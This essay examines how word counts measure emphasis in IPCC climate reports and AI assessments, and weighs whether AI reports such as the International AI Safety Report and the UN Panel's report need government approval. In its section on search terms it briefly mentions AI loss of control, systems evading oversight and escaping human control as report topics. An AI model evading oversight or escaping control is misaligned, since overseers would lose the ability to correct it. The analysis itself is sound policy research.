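Alternatively, the reports may mention 1.5 °C so often because governments asked about it when they requested the special report at the 2015 Paris summit. Jehn's team acknowledged this, suggesting that researchers might simply be meeting policymakers' demands. Removing the special report lowers the share of mentions for 1.5 °C in the sixth assessment only from 49% to 45%, but this does not rule out government influence, because scientists writing the other volumes also had reason to discuss the Paris goals and could cite research that the request had prompted.

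The 2015 Paris Agreement cannot explain the whole shift, because the main volumes of the fifth assessment came out in 2013 and 2014. That assessment's mentions had already moved strongly towards 2 °C, a goal governments formally adopted in 2010.

A request can also lower the share of other temperatures without removing a word about them. Suppose 100 of 500 mentions concern warming of 3 °C or more. If the authors add 500 mentions of 1.5 °C, the share for high warming falls from 20% to 10%, even though the reports still mention it 100 times. To tell whether coverage of high warming has shrunk, a reader needs the number of mentions and the length of the text as well as the share.

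### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) cited both counts to argue that researchers should study the worst possible outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. Luke Kemp had worked on both counts, so the article does not independently support them.

The article gives several reasons for the focus on lower warming: the Paris goals, scientists' reluctance to sound alarmist, the IPCC's consensus procedures, and the difficulty of assessing risks that interact. It also gives a newer forecast than the 2021 count did, of 2.1 °C to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100 on the current path. Given that forecast, the scarcity of references to 6 °C looks less worrying, but 3 °C is still well within the range.

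In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that catastrophes deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the highest-emission scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, made up about half of the total in the impacts volumes of the fifth and sixth assessments. They consider these scenarios implausible and worry that more attention to extremes would crowd out research on more likely futures.

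In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp's team argued that scenarios are a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. Each scenario describes human emissions, which could lead to a range of possible temperatures because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The team also pointed out that disaster could follow from lower warming if societies are fragile. This point weakens their own evidence too, because counting mentions of temperatures would miss research on such disasters.

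Both counts can be accurate. The sentence "Crop yields fall sharply under RCP8.5" adds one to the scenario count and nothing to the temperature count, although that scenario typically implies more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. "Governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C" adds one to the temperature count without reporting any research on a world that warm. Jehn's searches don't separate mentions of a temperature goal from findings about the effects of that much warming. The scenario count is better evidence of whether the IPCC reports consider the impacts of high warming at all, and it shows that they often do.

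In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) objected mainly that an agenda focused on catastrophe could make people feel hopeless and discourage action. They did not dispute the numbers.

### Text analysis of the AI assessments

The nearest equivalent covering both AI assessments is much weaker. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026) catalogues 103 documents on AI governance and related subjects, including the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report. An analyst labelled each document's themes and "frames", such as safety science or unequal access to AI. Between 2023 and 2026, safety science fell from 19% to 7% of the frames, while capacity and access rose to 24%, nearly four times its earlier share.

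These figures come from titles, summaries and the analyst's labels, because the foundation had not processed the full reports. The foundation also built the catalogue for work on sustainable development, so it may over-represent documents about access. Its page gives the number of legally binding documents as five in some places and six in another. Even if the trend is right, it describes a changing mixture of laws, declarations and reports, and is almost no evidence of how either AI assessment is worded.

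Close reading can find what a count misses. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the UN report's definition of AI with earlier ones, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and argues that successive definitions moved the people who build AI further from the systems they build. It also notes that the UN report elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". A search for words like "design" would count that passage but give no special weight to the definition, even though the definition can affect how readers understand the rest of the report.

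### How counts go wrong

Word counts first need to be corrected for the amount of text, because a longer assessment has more room to mention any topic. The same is true of a larger collection of documents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examines companies' annual reports and finds that 28 mentioned AI risk in 2020 and 643 did in 2025, a 23-fold increase. But the collection had also grown, and the share of reports mentioning AI risk rose about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%.

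A word count should exclude text that is not part of a report's argument. In the UN report, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the references fill nine of about 58 pages, and the 2026 Safety Report lists 1,451 references. A search of the whole file counts "risk" whenever it appears in the title of a cited article. It also counts headings twice if they are in the table of contents, and the UN Panel's name, printed beside page numbers, adds to the total for "independent".

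Choosing search terms is difficult. A reader interested in AI takeover would miss most of the relevant discussion by searching only for "takeover", because the usual term in the AI reports is "loss of control". The reports may also describe systems that evade oversight without using either term. But a broad list of terms picks up irrelevant uses. "Control" can refer to a control group, and a search for "safe" also finds "safeguard".

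*Brainrot* (2026), a study of whether AI researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, searched AI companies' model documentation for lists of keywords, then used the surrounding text to check that each word had the relevant meaning. Its list for safety includes "harm", "threat" and "jailbreak" as well as terms for narrower subjects such as violence. Longer lists tend to produce more matches, so anyone comparing two subjects should search for each equally thoroughly and publish both lists.

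A word count also doesn't distinguish warnings from reassurances. "AI systems could escape human control" and "No current system can escape human control" each count as one mention of escape. To judge how worried the authors are, a reader has to sort the mentions by what they claim.

Changes in scope also make word counts hard to compare between editions. Mentions of bias fell between the 2025 and 2026 Safety Reports mostly because the 2026 edition dropped it as a separate risk. A single total also doesn't show where a subject appears. For example, the 2026 edition mentions extinction only outside its executive summary.

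### A worked example

In an invented example, one report mentions loss of control 40 times in 100,000 words and the next mentions it 20 times in 60,000 words. The number of mentions halves, but the rate falls by only about 17%, from 4.0 to 3.3 per 10,000 words.

Let a and b be the numbers of mentions in the first and second reports, and A and B their lengths in words. The ratio of the rates and its rough 95% interval are:

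R = (b/B) ÷ (a/A)

Interval = R × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here √(1/40 + 1/20) is about 0.274, and exp(1.96 × 0.274) is about 1.71. Dividing and multiplying 0.83 by 1.71 gives an interval from 0.49 to 1.43, so the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about two fifths, including no change.

Even when the reader has counted every word, the comparison needs an interval to allow for chance differences in wording. Authors who consider a subject equally important in two reports will not mention it at exactly the same rate. They might write "this risk" in one paragraph and repeat the full phrase in another. At the old rate, the shorter report would have contained 24 mentions, and the count would have to fall to 12 or fewer before the interval excluded "no change".

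The formula assumes that one mention of a term doesn't make another more likely, but in real reports mentions cluster. The phrase "loss of control" may appear in every other sentence of a section on that topic and then not again for fifty pages. An editor may also replace one term with another throughout a chapter.

Clustering makes the true uncertainty larger. If the mentions in the example come in groups of four, the reports contain 10 and 5 separate groups. Using these counts in the square root widens the interval to between 0.28 and 2.44, which is too wide to reveal much. Counting the paragraphs that contain a phrase, instead of every use of it, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because neighbouring paragraphs often discuss the same subject.

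### Which comparisons are informative?

Comparing a draft with the final text gives the clearest evidence of what happened in between, because the authors, subject and research stay nearly the same. Mach and colleagues made this comparison for the IPCC's summaries, but drafts of the AI reports are not public.

Anyone can compare an AI report's summary with its body by counting words. If a danger takes up 10% of the body but 2% of the summary, the people who wrote the summary evidently gave it less prominence, and the reader can check which topics got more.

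Galiani and colleagues went beyond counting words and compared claims in the IPCC's policymaker summaries with matching claims in its technical summaries. They scored about 114,000 pairs, some of which matched the policymaker summaries with newspaper coverage instead. The lean towards severity came mainly from emphasising larger effects within the reported ranges, less from understating uncertainty, and almost none of it from selecting worst-case emissions scenarios.

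Galiani and colleagues' result is compatible with Jehn's because they compared one summary with another, while Jehn's team compared mentions of high warming with its probability. Comparing two parts of a report also doesn't reveal what they have in common. If the technical summary already relied heavily on high-emission scenarios, the policymaker summary could do the same and the comparison would show no shift.

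Comparing a report with the research behind it can reveal such shared habits. *Regulating AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reports by AI committees in US states. It compares the percentage of committee reports that mention each risk with the percentage of sources in the AI Risk Repository that do. The repository is a database of risks drawn from published work. Each document counts once per risk, so a report that repeats a word fifty times cannot distort the result. The paper also scores whether a report discusses a topic substantively or only mentions it in passing.

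The same method could compare an AI assessment with the works in its reference list. But the authors chose those works, so a subject they overlooked may be missing from both. A broader collection of research would be a fairer standard, although whoever selects it could also overlook subjects.

### Why a word is rare

There are several possible explanations for Jehn's counts. Researchers may have studied high warming too little, governments may have directed attention to their goals, or authors may have held back. Line-by-line approval is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 2021 count covered the full reports, not only the approved summaries, and the team found a similar pattern when it searched academic literature in Web of Science and Google Scholar. False matches prevented the team from giving reliable numbers for that search.

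Researchers can also use word counts to test explanations. In 2022 the team considered whether the IPCC mentioned lower temperatures because it had started to focus on mid-century, before most of the warming would occur. They counted the years mentioned in the last three assessments and found broadly similar distributions. This makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't show which of the others is right.

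*IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements* shows how easily people read a cause into a count. The IPCC's scale has five levels of confidence, but the compilers retrieved no sentences labelled "very low confidence" from the published reports. They wrote that almost no such statement makes it through peer review, but their search didn't test that explanation. Reviewers may have removed these statements, or authors may have thought such uncertain findings weren't worth including. The review drafts could show which happened more often.

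## Would government approval make AI assessments better or worse?

Line-by-line government approval would probably make AI assessments worse. It would delay reports that already go out of date within months, and the governments that host the leading AI companies could block findings about those companies. Governments might take findings more seriously if they had approved them, but there is little evidence for this, and several expert bodies have influenced policy without letting governments edit their reports.

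### How ozone experts finish their own summary

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has its own scientific panel. According to the *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, four co-chairs plan each assessment with advice from other researchers. Outside scientists review the drafts, then participants at a week-long meeting agree on the conclusions and finish the executive summary. WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2002) records that 133 scientists reviewed its chapters and the 74 people at the final meeting completed the summary themselves. Neither account includes a vote by governments.

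A second panel advises on technology and economics. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out its rules, which resemble those of the UN Panel. Governments nominate and appoint the members, who then accept no instructions from them. The members write by consensus and must "reflect any minority views appropriately". Observers cannot attend the meetings, and outsiders see drafts only if the panel lets them.

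An assessment can take years even when governments don't have to approve it. Work on the 2026 ozone assessment began in 2024, according to a timetable from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The meeting on the executive summary was scheduled for July 2026 and the full report for 31 December. Drafting and expert review take up most of that time.

### Approval with open files at IPBES

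The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments set up in 2012, uses much the same approval procedure as the IPCC. Its adopted procedures define approval as "detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus". Pouget and colleagues describe IPBES approval as typically less detailed than line-by-line scrutiny, which may be true of some sessions.

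IPBES also has a fast track for urgent topics, which skips the full planning exercise and one round of review. It keeps the approval session, so governments can still delay the result.

Once a report is final, IPBES publishes the drafts, the written comments from governments and experts, and the authors' replies. Readers still cannot see what delegates said to each other in side meetings.

### The Oxford proposal for a two-thirds vote

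While governments were negotiating the resolution on the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to industry or government, would write an annual report by consensus and include every credible position. The council would then vote on the report.

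The experts' text would stand by default. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. Fourteen governments could therefore protect a sentence that one persistent government could keep out of the summary at an IPCC session.

Those 14 governments could also block the whole report, because the council would have to approve the final text by a two-thirds vote. The damage would be limited, since the experts' working groups would publish their own reports without waiting for the council.

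A large bloc could rewrite the report as well. The Group of 77 has 134 of the UN's 193 member states. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the group would hold about 28 seats, one more than it would need to change any sentence. Its members want different things from AI, so they would rarely all vote together. But a finding that divides rich countries from poor ones, as the emissions figures did in 2014, could be at risk. Morse and colleagues also want the leading AI countries on the council, which might shift the balance away from the group.

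The General Assembly did not create such a council, so nobody has tried this design on an AI report. The table compares it with the designs in use.

| Design | Content | Speed | Political weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval (IPCC, IPBES) | Any government can hold up a sentence in the summary | Slow; an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years | High if governments agree, but they may end up with no summary |
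| Chair with final say (International AI Safety Report) | Depends heavily on one person's judgement | About a year, with shorter updates | Modest; governments do not commit to the findings |
| Self-governing appointed panel (UN Panel, ozone panels) | Members bargain with each other, not with governments | Under five months for the UN Panel's first report, over two years for the 2026 ozone assessment | Comes from the body that appointed the panel |
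| Two-thirds vote with recorded dissent (Oxford proposal) | Experts' wording stands unless 27 of 40 governments change it | One year, if the vote succeeds | Probably between the IPCC's and the UN Panel's |

### Do governments stand by what they approve?

The main argument for approval is that governments find it harder to disown findings they have agreed to. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's method, including approval, with providing the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement. They do not measure how much of that influence came from approval rather than the science. The lead author, Lucia Velasco, heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, so she is not a neutral judge of UN science panels.

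Governments can also withdraw support from a text they approved. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming and then helped stop a climate conference from welcoming the report.

Governments sometimes fail to agree on any text. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a *Global Environment Outlook* roughly every five years, with a summary that governments negotiate line by line. In October 2025, governments failed to approve the summary for the first time, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies.

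UNEP published the full report of more than 1,200 pages anyway. Robert Watson, one of the report's co-chairs, told reporters that the world had to eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades, a blunter statement than the delegates would have approved.

At the UN Environment Assembly in December, delegates could not agree on how to refer to the report and left it out of a decision on UNEP's strategy, although ministers welcomed its launch, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). An approved summary might have helped them agree. But governments that could not agree on a summary were likely to disagree about how to cite the report too, so the missing summary may not have caused the second failure.

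The ozone assessments show that experts can influence a treaty without government approval of their reports. NOAA's *International Ozone-Layer Assessments* credits the assessments with guiding policymakers as they strengthened the Montreal Protocol. NOAA helped write the assessments, but the treaty's members give similar credit to the panel on technology and economics. In a decision published by UNEP, they acknowledged that its independent work had "assisted the parties in arriving at well-informed decisions". The comparison with climate has limits, because replacing a limited group of chemicals is easier than replacing fossil fuels.

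A UN committee on radiation offers another precedent. Pouget and colleagues explain that governments review its drafts but do not approve them, and that the General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the findings to shape its safety standards. Governments could treat the UN Panel's reports the same way, adding political weight after publication without changing the text.

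The AI reports already have some influence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists, who noted that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. The public reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law, also draw partly on the Safety Report. These are modest borrowings, but China and California made them from a report that no government had approved.

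### A voice for countries without AI companies

Approval would give every member government a formal right to ask for changes. Currently, 29 countries have nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and no government comments formally on the UN Panel's drafts. A country with no AI industry may therefore have no say over the wording of reports on a technology it imports.

About three dozen countries dominated the IPCC's latest approvals, which suggests that large and experienced delegations would benefit most from government approval of AI assessments. Few governments have enough AI specialists to argue over a hundred technical sentences in a week.

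Government approval would probably also change what the reports emphasise. Before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An approved summary would probably give more space to skills, infrastructure and access to AI, which many developing countries would consider an improvement.

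### Delay, secrets and vetoes

Even the IPBES fast track normally gives governments and experts at least six weeks to comment. The authors must then revise the text, translators must put the summary into six languages, and governments receive it for a final review before the session. Suppose these steps added four months to an AI report. The UN Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 during the delay, and delegates would be approving a description of agents that newer ones had clearly overtaken.

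Delay matters most for capabilities and safeguards, the Safety Report's main subjects, and less for subjects that change slowly, such as how countries train workers or which languages AI handles poorly.

Another difficulty is that much of the evidence on AI is secret. IPCC authors defend a sentence by citing published research, but Pouget and colleagues point out that companies keep much of the data on the most advanced AI systems to themselves. If a delegate called a claim about AI hacking unproven, a company or security agency might hold the best evidence for it. The company's home government might even know that the claim was right and still have a commercial or military reason to object.

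Governments would likely also contest some published findings, such as the UN Panel's comparison of American and Chinese computing power. At an approval session, either country could ask to delete the comparison or replace it with a more flattering one, much as governments argued in 2014 over how to count emissions. Delegates could claim that a passage on cyberattacks was about military AI and therefore outside the mandate.

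Under consensus, a government can block a text without arguing its case. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that the United States "actually was quite quiet" at the October 2025 talks and announced its opposition only at the end. The United States has since opposed the appointment of the UN Panel's members and declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's report and the Safety Report both came out anyway, because neither process requires unanimity among governments. With line-by-line approval, the United States, which has the most AI computing power, could have stopped both summaries.

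### Separate tracks for scientists and governments

Pouget and colleagues anticipated much of this in August 2024, before governments agreed to create the UN Panel. They argued that no single report could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They proposed two reports instead: a broad UN report that scientists and governments would produce together over several years, roughly as the IPCC does, and an annual report on advanced AI controlled by independent scientists. They thought negotiating the UN report would itself be valuable, because the officials involved would also work on AI policy elsewhere.

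Only half of this plan has happened. The Safety Report continues as the independent track, but the UN also chose an expert-led panel, whose annual report does not require government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks and still miss the political benefits of involving governments.

The UN Panel's first report only partly supports the warning about dilution. It does not mention extinction, but its statements on loss of control and cyberattacks are in some ways blunter than the Safety Report's.

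The political benefits are harder to judge. All 193 member states could take part in the Geneva Dialogue, where the Panel presented its report, and the United States sent a White House adviser. Some participants in the July discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

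The independent track also lacks the permanent host that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it. They compared three candidates: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body. They rated the OECD most competent but worried about its limited membership, while the Science Council seemed more inclusive but had less secure funding. In 2026 most of the Safety Report's secretariat still worked for the UK government.

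They also wanted the two projects to share some experts without being so closely linked that there was pressure to harmonise their findings. Bengio leads both, which makes coordination easy but links the projects more closely than this advice suggests.

Governments that want an agreed text on AI can still negotiate one separately, through the "common understandings" that the UN resolution asks for.

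### Should AI researchers settle it themselves?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes relying on researchers instead of governments to build consensus. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but argues that no institution yet helps AI researchers move closer to agreement.

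The proposal starts with small trials. A working group could meet throughout the year, a special track could invite papers that reconcile conflicting evidence, and the conference could hold debates and survey its participants. Bommasani suggests beginning with technical questions that policy depends on. For example, the Biden administration required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good indicator of danger.

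Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on better ways to measure them.

The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem, because companies help fund NeurIPS and send many of its participants. Bommasani would manage this with rules like those the conference uses for conflicts of interest in peer review, but those rules deal with individual papers and would not change who answers a survey. A statement from NeurIPS would also carry little diplomatic weight, since no government would have helped produce it. The surveys still look worthwhile because they could show how opinions are distributed without anyone having to negotiate wording.

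### Cheaper remedies

People want government approval largely as a way to check the authors, and the two AI projects could provide that check without giving governments a veto.

AI assessment bodies could publish drafts, review comments and replies after each report comes out, as IPBES does. Editors would have to remove confidential company data and details that could help an attacker. Some nominees would probably write more cautiously or make their objections by phone. But the written record would show, for example, whether a government or company had asked the Safety Report's team not to name China or Anthropic in its account of a cyberattack.

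Minority statements take even less effort, and both projects have allowed them. But few people use them, perhaps because dissenting publicly over a single phrase is awkward. The Panel could instead report how many of its 40 members disagreed with a finding, without naming them, so that readers would know what "broad consensus" meant in each case.

Stated confidence levels would help readers tell a cautious phrase from a weak finding. The IPCC uses fixed terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. For AI, however, the evidence often cannot support a precise figure, and experts may bargain over the label as they now do over the wording. To reduce the bargaining, members could write down their estimates before discussing them. The report could then print the whole range, since "1% to 40%" for some danger would be more informative than "experts disagree".

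Each project could also add a page listing the subjects it considered and left out, with a reason for each: outside the mandate, too little evidence, no agreement or no space. IPBES does part of this in advance, because its planning documents must identify the main issues and any serious gaps in knowledge before the authors start. Campaigners for the omitted subjects would complain, and members might argue over which reason to print. But the page would take little time to write, and it could have shown whether the UN Panel discussed human extinction and failed to agree, or never discussed it.
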